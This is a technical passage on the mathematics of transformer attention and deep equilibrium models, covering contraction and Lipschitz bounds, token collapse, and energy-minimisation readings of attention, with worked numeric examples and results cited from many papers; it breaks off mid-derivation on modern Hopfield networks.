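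A small error does not guarantee that z is close to a fixed point unless q is known. The map 0.999z has its fixed point at 0, yet at z = 1 its error is only 0.001, although the fixed point is a distance of 1 away. Some designers build a model to meet the theorem's conditions from the start. *Unsupervised Deep Equilibrium Model Learning for Large-Scale Channel Estimation with Performance Guarantees* (2025) describes such a model for wireless communication. Training keeps the stretching factor of the learned component below 1, and a suitable step size keeps the other component's factor at 1, so the whole pass contracts.

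The earlier condition on the eigenvalues of J at the fixed point is weaker. If the largest of their absolute values, called the spectral radius, is below 1, passes that start nearby converge, but they need not get closer at every step. Consider the map

f(u, v) = (0.5u + 10v, 0.5v)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the fixed point is the origin. Starting from (0, 1), the passes give (10, 0.5), (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625). The state converges to the origin, but the first pass moves it about ten times as far away. Reading 2, that each pass moves the state nearer the fixed point, therefore requires more than a small spectral radius. It also depends on how distance is measured, since this map is a contraction if differences in v count a hundred times as much as differences in u. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) uses such weighted distances because they allow a more expressive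 set of networks.

Repeated passes through the earlier block −z + 4x stayed at a constant distance from its fixed point. With a steeper slope, the passes move away from the fixed point. For example, f(z) = 2.2 − 1.2z has its only fixed point at 1, but repeated passes from 0 give 2.2, −0.44, 2.73 and −1.07, each 1.2 times as far from 1 as the last. Newton's method instead looks for the zero of g(z) = f(z) − z = 2.2 − 2.2z. It uses the slope of g, −2.2, to move from 0 to 2.2/2.2 = 1 in one step.

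Averaging the old state with the new one also makes the iteration converge here. The map becomes 0.5z + 0.5f(z) = 1.1 − 0.1z, and the passes give 1.1, 0.99 and 1.001. Without averaging, if the block replaces negative results with zero, the passes alternate between 0 and 2.2 forever. Normalisation also bounds the states, so an unstable fixed point can produce oscillation instead of unlimited growth, much as in the 2019 attention stacks.

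A contraction always has a unique fixed point, but the example also shows that a map can have one without being a contraction. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* therefore overstates the requirement in saying that a unique solution is guaranteed "only if" the map is a contraction.

### How strongly attention can amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. A map is a contraction if this constant is below 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

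The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every token and returns their mean. A small change to the token makes the weights unequal, and the resulting change in the mean grows with the spread of the other tokens. With single-number tokens, and queries, keys and values equal to the tokens themselves, the output's derivative with respect to the zero token is the variance of all the tokens plus 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. This derivative is 6 + 1/3 for the tokens 0, 3 and −3, and 600 + 1/3 for 0, 30 and −30.

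Normalisation rules out such extremes by limiting the length of the vectors. Castin and colleagues derived a bound for attention on tokens of length at most R. For the masked attention that language models use, where each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, the bound is

Lip ≤ √3 ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )

V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With 150 tokens and R, ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ all equal to 1, the bound is about 30. Certifying a contraction with this bound would require shrinking the value matrix more than thirtyfold.

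Attention can actually produce this growth with √n, because when many tokens attend to the same one, moving that token moves all their outputs at once. For unmasked attention with V equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues proved that some inputs produce an amplification of at least √(n − 1)/2, which is 6.1 for 150 tokens. The result holds only up to a certain sequence length, which they checked is far beyond the lengths BERT and GPT-2 handle. Other inputs produce less amplification, and a sequence of identical tokens gives exactly 1.

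They also measured the constant around real inputs, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly as n to the power ¼ on these passages, but as √n on inputs built to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer token vectors. Because these measurements cover only the attention layer, they give reason not to assume that a complete block contracts near its fixed point, but they don't show that it fails to. A July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still lists only local bounds for dot-product attention.

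### Token collapse and the role of the input

Iterating attention can also converge to a fixed point where the tokens no longer differ. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and queries, keys and values again equal the tokens. The first token's scores are 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so its weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and its new value is 0.76. The second token moves to −0.76. Further passes give ±0.40, ±0.063 and ±0.00024, because each pass roughly cubes the values once they are small.

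Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved a general version of this in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021). Without skip connections or feedforward layers, stacked attention drives all tokens towards the same vector at a doubly exponential rate, meaning the exponent grows exponentially with depth. Skip connections and feedforward layers counteract this convergence.

If the value matrix is the identity, as in the example, any state in which all tokens are identical is a fixed point, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. There are infinitely many such states, and none preserves the differences between words. Iterating pure attention can therefore reach a fixed point quickly while destroying the information needed for the task.

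Input injection changes where the iteration ends. Suppose every pass in the example also adds 0.3 to the first token and −0.3 to the second. If the tokens start at zero, they go to ±0.30, ±0.327 and ±0.335, and settle at about ±0.34, so they stay distinct. If they start at ±1, they go to ±1.06 and ±1.16 and then grow without limit, though normalisation would prevent this. In the DEQ-Transformer, the injected input keeps the queries, keys and values of different words distinct even if their hidden states coincide.

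### The Jacobian of repeated self-attention

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied a repeated attention layer with both input injection and normalisation. Its update is

z ← N( z + η (x + A(z)) )

Here A is multi-head attention, η is a step size, and N rescales each token's vector to length 1 and then multiplies its entries by learned scales. They showed that the Jacobian of the whole update satisfies

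‖J‖ ≤ (γ/R) (1 + η ‖J_A‖)

where γ is the largest learned scale in absolute value, J_A is the Jacobian of attention, and R is now a lower bound on the length of the vectors before normalisation. Rescaling a vector of length 5 to length 1 also shrinks small changes to it by a factor of 5. If γ = η = 1 and ‖J_A‖ = 3, the bound is 0.8 for R = 5, enough for a contraction if it holds for all states. For R = 2 it is 2, which guarantees nothing.

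The same division limits oscillation. If each step adds a vector perpendicular to the state, the state spirals outwards, because the new vector is always slightly longer than the old one. Normalisation restores the length, which stops the growth but not the turning, so the state may never settle.

Tomihari and Karakida tested which behaviour trained models exhibit by measuring the Lyapunov exponent, roughly the average logarithm of the factor by which a pass multiplies a small difference between two states. Nearby states converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive. They trained models to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 passes, varying the step size and the size of the weights. Only models with normalisation reached high accuracy, and their exponents were close to zero. The largest exponent of the successful models was about 0.1, so differences in the most sensitive direction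 grow by about 10% per pass and about fivefold over 16 passes. Tomihari and Karakida found similar exponents for image classification and language modelling.

An attracting fixed point would give a negative exponent once the state had settled, so these models were probably not settling at one. Their accuracy still improved when they ran for more passes than in training. Versions with symmetric weights, which guarantee that an energy falls, had negative exponents and solved fewer puzzles. A penalty that pulled the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix towards 1 helped, which also suggests that preserving differences works better than shrinking them.

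The evidence is a correlation across small models that had no feedforward layers, masking or position information. The models also ran for a fixed number of passes instead of solving for an equilibrium. Even so, the results count against the idea that repeated attention must contract to compute well.

### Remedies and their cost

Designers who do want a guarantee have to restrict the block. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, worked with blocks of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a common activation function. They require that for some m > 0 and every vector v,

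vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m) ‖v‖²

The matrix may turn or reverse a difference between two states by any amount, but the part of the result that points in the original direction must be shorter than the original difference. The quarter turn satisfies the condition with m = 1, and multiplication by −1.2 satisfies it with m = 2.2. Multiplication by 1.2 violates it. Writing W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ enforces the condition for any matrices A and B, so training can adjust A and B freely. The block then has exactly one fixed point.

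Plain passes may still fail to reach the fixed point. Winston and Kolter therefore use damped passes, which combine a fraction α of the new state with 1 − α of the old one. These converge if α is below 2m/‖I − W‖². For 2.2 − 1.2z that limit is 0.91, slightly less than the α = 1 of a plain pass. In a network they trained on CIFAR-10, damped passes failed to converge whenever α was above 0.125. They trained with a different solver, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive α but requires inverting a matrix containing W.

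The best monotone network reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 with one million parameters. Bai and colleagues report 93.6% for an unrestricted equilibrium model, but it has ten million parameters, so the gap can't be attributed to the restriction alone. Unrestricted equilibrium models with the same structure as the small monotone networks diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 Broyden iterations. The theory does not extend to standard attention, because it assumes a fixed matrix W, while attention computes its mixing weights from the current state.

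Jacobian regularisation, the 2021 penalty on the size of J, applies to attention blocks. It penalises the sum of the squared entries of J, and the square root of that sum is never smaller than the spectral radius. Multiplying J by one random vector is enough to give an unbiased estimate of the sum without computing the full matrix. The version that normalises before each layer diverged without the penalty, but with it reached a perplexity of 24.5 using 14 evaluations.

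The penalty helps in practice but does not guarantee stability. A Jacobian that halves each of 110,000 numbers has a spectral radius of 0.5, but its penalised norm is 166, so a large norm is little evidence of instability. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty only eases the growing instability. The penalty also acts only at the fixed point, whereas the solver has to cross other regions to get there. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) therefore applies it at a random point along the solver's path, which can exceed 80 iterations in its experiments.

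A full contraction guarantee demands more changes. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka rebuilt a convolutional image model so that they could set an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant. They limited the convolutions, reduced the slope of the activation function, and removed the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation. They also replaced skip connections z + h(z) with weighted averages of z and h(z). On CIFAR-10 they found:

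| Model | Accuracy | Evaluations per test input | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale model | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1.00× |
| Lipschitz version, L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| Lipschitz version, L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| Lipschitz version, L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75× |

The guarantee requires L below 1, which only the last row satisfies. It converges quickly because a pass with L = 0.03 removes at least 97% of the distance to the fixed point, so the first pass from zero already gives nearly the final answer. The tradeoff for the guarantee is that further iteration can contribute little. With the Jacobian penalty instead, the original model reached 91.86% in the same comparison and trained 2.22 times as fast, but without a guarantee.

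The changes that had the largest effect were to parts that transformers also have. When Sato and Iiduka put the division by the standard deviation back into the L = 1.0 version, the solver again used all 18 permitted evaluations. With plain skip connections, accuracy rose to 93.35%, but the solver needed 14.5 evaluations. Dividing by the standard deviation bounds the state, which ensures that a fixed point exists, but it can greatly amplify small differences when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Sato and Iiduka left out the DEQ-Transformer because its structure is too different.

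Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between query and key, and used the same matrix to compute both. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens, and dividing its output by a bound on that constant makes the attention layer a contraction. On character-level text from Penn Treebank, a six-layer model with the contracting version had a test loss of 1.103, against 1.021 for ordinary attention. With 16 layers its loss fell to 1.029, close to ordinary attention's best result of 1.017 with eight layers. The contracting version also trained stably at 18 layers with a fixed learning rate, while ordinary attention failed beyond ten layers.

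The guarantee covers the layer h but not the block z + h(z), because Kim and colleagues kept the skip connection, and z + h(z) need not be a contraction even when h is. They used the property to invert the residual step. Given y = z + h(z), repeating z ← y − h(z) recovers z. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) includes the skip connection by treating attention as a gradient step with a suitably limited step size. It shows that changes to one token's vector don't grow while the context stays fixed, but the effect of changing the context is bounded by a separate constant that may exceed 1. A contraction of the whole hidden state would require controlling both kinds of change.

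## When an attention step is a descent step on an objective

A contraction guarantees that repeated passes converge, but not that each pass lowers a stated objective, which is Reading 3. That reading needs a separate argument, which in its strictest form has three premises: a pass through the block is a gradient step, f(z) = z − η∇E(z), for some function E; E can be written down; and E describes more about the model than the fact that it converges. An ordinary attention layer fails the first premise, so most work on the question either weakens that premise or changes the layer.

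### The symmetry condition

A pass f can be a gradient step, f(z) = z − η∇E(z), only if its Jacobian is symmetric, as the mixed derivatives of the quarter turn showed. If f is smooth on the whole space and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then f is a gradient step, because integrating z − f(z) along any path from a chosen starting point gives ηE up to a constant.

The map f(u, v) = (−v/2, u/2) rotates a point by a quarter turn and halves its distance from the origin. Iterating it converges to 0, but it fails the test. At every point of the unit circle, the move f(z) − z has a component of ½ in the anticlockwise direction. If the moves were gradient descent steps of size η on an energy, the energy would drop by a total of π/η over one anticlockwise lap. This is impossible, because the lap ends where it began and the energy must return to its starting value.

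Attention can fail the symmetry test even when its weight matrices are as simple as possible. Take two single-number tokens, 1 and 0, with queries, keys and values equal to the tokens. The token at 0 has scores of zero, so it gives both tokens a weight of 0.5, and its output changes at a rate of 0.5 with respect to the other token. The token at 1 gives the other token a weight of 0.27, and its output changes at a rate of 0.07 with respect to that token. The rates differ because the softmax normalises each token's weights separately.

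In a language model such as GPT-2, the mask allows each token's update to depend only on that token and earlier ones. The Jacobian can therefore be symmetric only if no token influences any other. So a masked attention layer that moves information between tokens is never a plain gradient step on one function of the whole hidden state, whatever its weights.

Two weaker claims can still hold. A pass may lower an objective without following its gradient exactly, as when the shrunken quarter turn reduces the squared distance to 0. Alternatively, each token may take a gradient step on its own objective, which treats the other tokens as constants.

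### The triviality objection

Saying that a pass lowers some function means little unless something restricts the choice of function. Every contraction lowers the distance to its fixed point. It also lowers the fixed-point error, because

‖f(f(z)) − f(z)‖ ≤ q ‖f(z) − z‖

Maps that converge at a steady rate without contracting also have a function that each pass lowers, namely the sum of the state's distances from the fixed point, now and after every later pass. Each pass removes the first term of this sum. This works even for the earlier map whose first pass moves the state ten times as far away. Every fixed point also minimises the squared fixed-point error, even if repeated passes move the state away from it. Without further conditions, it is therefore uninformative to say that a convergent map lowers some function or that a fixed point is a stationary point of some function.

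Reading 3 therefore requires an explicit formula, stated before anyone runs the model. To be informative, the formula should also be simpler than the passes it summarises, which rules out a sum over the future path. Most importantly, it should predict behaviour that nobody used to construct it. For example, if the energy is low when tokens are similar, then extra passes should make them more similar, and measuring the tokens could refute this prediction.

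### An energy for softmax attention

Yang, Huang and Wipf offered a candidate in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*. For tokens z₁, …, zₙ their energy is

E(z) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−½‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) + ½ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²

Each pair of tokens contributes −1 if the two coincide and almost 0 if they are far apart. The second sum penalises long vectors.

The derivation uses majorisation and minimisation, a technique that replaces a difficult function with a simpler one lying above it. As a function of s, −exp(−s) bends downwards, so its graph lies below each of its tangents. Yang and colleagues put ½‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² in place of s and use the tangent at the current state. The slope of that tangent is

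γᵢⱼ = exp(−½‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

Holding these slopes constant turns the pairwise part of the energy into a weighted sum of squared distances, ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², plus a constant. This convex quadratic equals the original pairwise term at the current state and lies above it everywhere else, so any step that lowers the quadratic lowers the original term by at least as much.

A gradient step on the bowl pulls each token towards the others in proportion to the slopes. If each token divides its gradient by its own total slope, the step lands on a weighted average:

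zᵢ ← Σⱼ γᵢⱼ zⱼ / Σⱼ γᵢⱼ

Expanding the squared distance turns this into attention. The exponent −½‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² equals zᵢ·zⱼ − ½‖zᵢ‖² − ½‖zⱼ‖², and the part that depends only on token i cancels between numerator and denominator. What remains is

zᵢ ← Σⱼ βⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ),  βⱼ = exp(−½‖zⱼ‖²)

This is softmax attention with queries, keys and values equal to the tokens, except that the factor βⱼ reduces the weight of long vectors. Because the total in the denominator differs from token to token, the update is a preconditioned gradient step, which the symmetry condition does not rule out.

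The earlier pair of tokens at 1 and −1 provides a check. Their lengths are equal, so the factors βⱼ cancel, and the tokens move as before to ±0.76 and then ±0.40. The energy falls from −1.27 to −2.05 and then to −3.30. Its minimum is −4, reached when both tokens are at 0. Here the passes minimise the difference between the tokens, which fits the collapse that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved for stacked attention.

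Yang and colleagues' argument proves that the pairwise part of the energy falls at every pass unless all the tokens coincide. They state their theorem for the whole energy, saying that the update never raises it and leaves it unchanged only at a stationary point. That is too strong, because the averaging step ignores the penalty on length. Identical tokens with a non-zero value stay where they are, although moving them towards 0 would lower the energy. Tokens at 30, 30 and 29 move to about 29.77, 29.77 and 29.55, which lowers the pairwise part by 1.48 but raises the length penalty by 2.14, so the total rises by 0.66. If a normalisation also returns every token to one common length after each pass, the penalty is constant and the pairwise part still cannot rise.

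Ordinary softmax weights leave out the factors βⱼ, and without them a step can increase the pairwise part of the objective. For example, tokens at 3, 0 and −1 move to about 3.00, 0.67 and −0.68, which raises the pairwise part from −4.24 to −3.94. The token at 0 gives all three tokens equal weight, so it moves towards the token at 3 and away from its nearest neighbour at −1. When all tokens have the same length, the factors cancel and this discrepancy disappears.

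A change of coordinates introduces learned weights. If the energy measures distances between W_aᵀzᵢ instead of zᵢ, where W_a is an invertible matrix, the scores become zᵢᵀW_aW_aᵀzⱼ. The combined query-key matrix W_aW_aᵀ is symmetric, so the score between two tokens is the same in both directions. Transformer training does not enforce this symmetry.

The energy also has no term for the task. In their experiments with trained models, Yang and colleagues replaced the penalty ½‖zᵢ‖² with ½‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the token's original input, to avoid degenerate states. For two tokens with inputs at 1 and −1, the minimum then lies at about ±0.22, so the tokens move closer together but remain distinct. This energy still only balances agreement between tokens against closeness to their inputs, so any connection to the correct answer has to come from training.

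### From the attention layer to the block

The feedforward layer needs its own energy. Yang and colleagues use a quadratic function of each token separately, so that a gradient step multiplies the token by a symmetric matrix. The operation max(0, ·) then moves the state to the nearest state without negative entries, as in Kolter's example. The intended objective is the sum of the two energies, restricted to states without negative entries.

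A block, however, takes its two steps in sequence, and each step is based on only one of the energies. For example, suppose the energies are ½(z − 1)² and ½(z + 1)² in one dimension, so that their sum is smallest at 0. With a step size of ½, a step on the first energy moves z from 0 to 0.5, and a step on the second then moves it to −0.25. As the two steps are repeated, z approaches an alternation between 1/3 and −1/3 rather than settling at 0. With a step size of 0.1, the alternation is between about 0.05 and −0.05.

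A pass through this two-step block that starts at −1/3 returns to −1/3, so −1/3 is a fixed point of the block. Repeated passes reach it, but the gradient of the summed energy is not zero there. A block's fixed point therefore need not be a stationary point of the summed energy, even when both halves of the block are exact gradient steps.

Yang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With small enough steps, the sum falls whenever the state is outside a ball of finite radius around the optimum, but it may rise inside the ball. For the transformer energy, which is not convex, the ball contains the optimum of the convex upper bound from the tangent argument. Reducing both step sizes shrinks the ball but requires more passes.

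This theory covers a model that differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways. Its weight matrices are symmetric, and all layers share them, since every pass has to lower the same function. The feedforward layer has one matrix instead of two. Skip connections either take the form (1 − α)z + αA(z), where A is attention, or run from the original input. An ordinary block computes z + A(z). The main derivation leaves out layer normalisation.

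The supplement to *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* suggests ways to relax some of these restrictions. Centring a vector and rescaling it can each count as a gradient step on an additional energy term, although this adds steps to the alternation. A wider network with shared weights can imitate a finite number of different layers, much as in the copying theorem of Bai and colleagues, and wider symmetric networks can imitate asymmetric ones. These constructions produce a different network with similar outputs, so they do not show that the original network's passes lower any objective.

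Yang and colleagues also measured the energy after each layer of their simplified 12-layer models, using 200 test texts from two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST2. The average energy fell from each layer to the next, and the models had not reached the region where it fluctuates. The conditions on convexity and step size, which are hard to verify directly, therefore did not seem to cause problems in practice.

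The result held both for random weights and after 2,000 training steps. A falling energy therefore comes from the architecture and is not evidence that a model has learned its task. The models had symmetric weights by design, so the measurement does not show whether the energy would fall in BERT or GPT-2.

### Blocks derived from an energy

Other designers start from an energy and accept whatever block it produces. *Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks* (2021) does this for equilibrium models without attention. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the block is

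z ← Wᵀσ(Wz + u(x))

where σ is an activation function and u(x) is a transformation of the input. Each pass is a proximal step. Instead of following the gradient at the current state, it moves to the state that minimises the energy plus half the squared distance travelled. Staying put would cost nothing in distance, so a proximal step can never raise the energy, and the block's fixed points are the energy's stationary points.

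The design passes the symmetry test because the same matrix appears on both sides of the activation. The Jacobian is WᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of σ's slopes. If the activation never decreases, the Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues. In one dimension, such a block cannot have a negative slope, so it cannot represent the earlier block −z + 4x, whose passes oscillate. The design also limits what the model can compute, because between one activation and the next the state is always multiplied by WWᵀ rather than by an arbitrary matrix.

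The same work addresses blocks with many fixed points. It mixes each pass with a descent step on a second, convex function and gradually reduces that step's weight to zero. The resulting solutions converge to the fixed point that minimizes the second function, so a designer can select a fixed point by choosing that function.

*Energy Transformer* (2023) brings attention into such a design. Its attention energy is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens:

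E_att = −(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·qᵢ)

Here β is a positive constant, and the inner sum leaves out token i. A second term, based on a Hopfield network, plays the role of the feedforward layer. The model has no value matrix, because the derivative of the scores already determines what each token receives. *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) points out that a single recurrent block replaces the usual stack of layers.

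Both terms take the same normalised state, and the block follows the gradient of their sum in one move. This avoids the alternation that keeps an ordinary block away from the optimum. Layer normalisation fits in as well. The block changes the raw state, while the energy depends on the normalised state g, so the update is

z ← z − α ∂E/∂g

For a small step, the change in energy is approximately −α(∂E/∂g)ᵀM(∂E/∂g), where M is the Jacobian of the normalisation. If all entries share one learned scale, M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the change cannot be positive. Ordinary transformers use a separate scale for each entry, which generally makes M asymmetric.

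The design has found specialised uses. *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025), for example, applies it to filling in fluid flows from a few observations. It has done less well as a general replacement for the transformer. Hu, Zou and Xu (2026), in *HYPER-SET*, compared several models that apply one block repeatedly to classify images:

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1K |
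|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.38 million | 89.90% | 61.89% | 69.44% | 66.94% |
| Energy Transformer | 2.39 million | 76.39% | 50.60% | 36.68% | 34.24% |
| Hyper-SET, width 512 | 2.39 million | 90.11% | 63.41% | 70.16% | 62.76% |
| Hyper-SET, width 640 | 3.40 million | 89.96% | 64.60% | 69.31% | 66.21% |

Hu and colleagues designed Hyper-SET and ran the comparison themselves, so the Energy Transformer may not have had its best settings. Hyper-SET's results against an ordinary block are more informative here. A block derived from an energy can match an ordinary one on small image datasets, but on the largest dataset it fell about four points behind at equal size and stayed slightly behind with 43% more parameters.

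Its attention energy has the opposite sign. For each head, Hu and colleagues project every token to a vector sᵢ of fixed length and define

E_att = (1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β sᵢ·sⱼ)

With β = 1 and two vectors of length 1, this energy is 3.39 if the vectors coincide and 2.25 if they point in opposite directions. Lowering it therefore drives tokens apart, whereas lowering the energy of Yang and colleagues draws them together. Hu and colleagues chose repulsion to prevent token collapse. Lowering a feedforward energy, −½ Σᵢ Σₘ max(0, dₘ·zᵢ)², pulls each token towards learned directions dₘ.

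Both constructions resemble attention, so we can infer little about the objective from the presence of a softmax average. The sign of the layer's update to the state determines whether the update attracts or repels. An ordinary value matrix can attract in some directions and repel in others.

The gradient of Hyper-SET's energy also contains a term that ordinary attention lacks. Token i appears in its own logarithm and in the logarithm of every other token, so the gradient with respect to token i includes both the usual average, weighted by how much token i attends to the others, and an extra term weighted by how much the others attend to token i. Hyper-SET therefore computes two softmaxes, one along the rows and one along the columns of the score matrix, and uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values. Its feedforward layer likewise uses one matrix for the input and its transpose for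 the output.

On difficult Sudoku puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, Hyper-SET solved 54.7% of boards after 24 passes, compared with 49.3% for a transformer that also repeated one block. With 48 passes at test time, they solved 57.2% and 51.2%. The Energy Transformer made no useful predictions on these puzzles. Tomihari and Karakida had found that symmetric weights hurt performance on Sudoku, so symmetry alone cannot explain their result. Repulsion between tokens may explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

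Hu and colleagues also measured the energy. On CIFAR-10, the total energy fell over all 12 passes while accuracy rose. On Sudoku, it fell over the 24 passes used in training and kept falling smoothly beyond them. This is stronger evidence than a proof about the design alone, because the step sizes were not constrained to be positive.

However, a small network sets the step sizes from the original input and the number of the current pass, so the model applies a slightly different map at each pass. It can lower the same energy throughout, but unlike a deep equilibrium model, it has no single block f whose fixed point defines its output. When the step size was held constant, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.1% to 81.5% with a step size of 0.1 and to 25.8% with 0.5.

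### A separate objective for each token

The remaining option is to keep attention closer to its standard form and give each token its own objective. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, borrow this objective from physics. A token z has an energy Eᵢ = ½‖z − Whᵢ‖² with respect to every token hᵢ it attends to, as if a spring connected them. The free energy combines these with a set of weights pᵢ that add up to one:

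F = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ + T Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The first sum favours putting all the weight on the nearest token, the second favours spreading it out, and the temperature T sets the balance. For a given z, the weights that minimise the free energy are a softmax, proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/T), and the minimum is −T log Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/T).

Suppose that z and all the vectors Whᵢ have the same length ρ. Then Eᵢ is ρ² − z·Whᵢ, and the weights become those of ordinary dot-product attention. If we substitute this expression and then differentiate with respect to z, a gradient step gives

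z ← z + η Σᵢ pᵢWhᵢ

This is an attention layer with the standard skip connection. The matrix W, which combines queries and keys, need not be symmetric, and taking the hᵢ to be the earlier tokens accounts for the mask. With several heads, the objective is the average of the heads' free energies.

An attention step still matches a descent step only if the value matrix is a multiple of the query-key matrix W, but trained layers learn the two separately. Ren and colleagues suggest that a value matrix without this constraint may let the model find a better path, but the model then no longer follows steepest descent on this energy. The account also gives no energy for the feedforward layer that follows attention.

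Assuming equal lengths simplifies the formula, but it also makes the part of the objective that depends on direction concave (it bends downwards), with no minimum in the interior. For example, with a single neighbour for which Whᵢ = 1, each step adds η to z, so z grows without limit. Ren and colleagues prove that the local minima lie on the boundary, where z has its maximum permitted length. Normalisation therefore determines where z can stop as it moves in the direction given by the layer.

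Holding the other tokens constant is the most consequential assumption. Suppose that two tokens in the plane attend only to each other and that W is a quarter turn. Leaving out constants, their objectives are −z₁·Wz₂ and −z₂·Wz₁. These always sum to zero, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Each token takes a gradient step on its own objective, but the sum of the objectives never decreases. When all tokens move simultaneously, as they do in a transformer, a descent step for each token does not imply descent for the whole state.

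The earlier *Centroid Transformers* (Wu, Liu and Liu, 2021) instead treats the updated tokens as cluster centres and holds the input tokens constant. A gradient step on its clustering objective moves each centre according to how strongly the inputs attend to it. Ren and colleagues' step in Hyper-SET uses only the first part of the gradient and this one uses only the second, so neither follows the full gradient when the same tokens serve as both centres and inputs. Wu and colleagues also suggest training the value function separately in practice, in which case the update no longer exactly matches a gradient step. On a benchmark of three-dimensional shapes, one, two and three steps gave accuracies of 93.1%, 93.2% and 93.2%, so extra steps on the objective hardly improved accuracy.

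Ren and colleagues tested their account indirectly, reasoning that if attention is gradient descent, better optimisation methods should lead to better attention layers. They trained GPT-style models with 30 to 160 million parameters on MiniPile, a collection of one million texts. Two variants carried momentum, a running sum of earlier updates, from layer to layer. Both learned faster than standard attention at every size. A third variant was based on Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose a more direct step, and consistently did worse than standard attention. A simplified version of it roughly matched standard attention and was slightly better in the two largest models.

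These results show that the analogy can inspire useful designs. They are weak evidence that the models minimise the free energy, because the experiments compared training losses and did not track the free energy across layers. Momentum also gives each layer an extra connection to earlier ones, which might help for unrelated reasons, and Ren and colleagues applied it to the feedforward layers too. The Newton variant performed even worse without the value matrix, so the value matrix seems to be useful even though it breaks the correspondence.

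Two more recent papers extend the approach to language models. *NRGPT* (2025) describes a GPT-style model in which a transformer block is the gradient of an energy, formed by adding the attention and feedforward energies. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) instead interprets each attention or feedforward layer as a single gradient step on an energy, without iterating to a fixed point. This distinction matters when every layer has different weights, because each layer can then have a different energy, and a step that lowers one layer's energy might not lower the next layer's.

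## How close one attention step comes to the stationary point

Under Reading 4, a single pass must land close to the stationary point as well as lower a stated energy. One attention layer solves each of two small problems exactly in a single pass, but the stationary point has to solve both at once. How close one pass comes to that point depends on how distinct the tokens are.

### Two problems that one pass solves exactly

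One of these problems is to choose the weights. Given scores s₁, …, sₙ, softmax returns the positive weights, adding up to one, that maximise

Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ − (1/β) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

This is the tradeoff in Ren and colleagues' free energy with the sign reversed. The first sum is the average score, and the rest is the entropy of the weights divided by the inverse temperature β, which is 1/√d in transformers. With scores of 2 and 0 and β = 1, the softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12 give a total of 2.13. Putting all the weight on the first token gives 2, and equal weights give 1.69.

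The other problem is to choose the output. For fixed weights, the attention output is the vector a that minimises

½ Σⱼ pⱼ ‖vⱼ − a‖²

The gradient of this function is a − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum from any starting point.

Reading 4 is therefore literally true for both problems. This is a modest result, because any weighted average minimises the weighted squared distance, so an untrained layer solves the output problem as well as a trained one. The weights are also optimal only for the current scores, and the output is optimal only for the current weights. If the output becomes the next query, the scores change, and the old weights are no longer optimal. A stationary point of the combined problem is a state where both solutions hold at once.

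### A memory with a one-step guarantee

A Hopfield network, or associative memory, stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged or partial one, recovers the stored pattern that fits best. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) summarises the classical version of 1982, which lowers a quadratic energy and keeps only the sign of each entry after an update. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version whose states and patterns are ordinary vectors. For stored patterns x₁, …, x_N its energy is, up to a constant,

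E(z) = ½‖z‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·z)

The first term keeps the state from growing without limit, and the second rewards a state that matches a stored pattern. The gradient is

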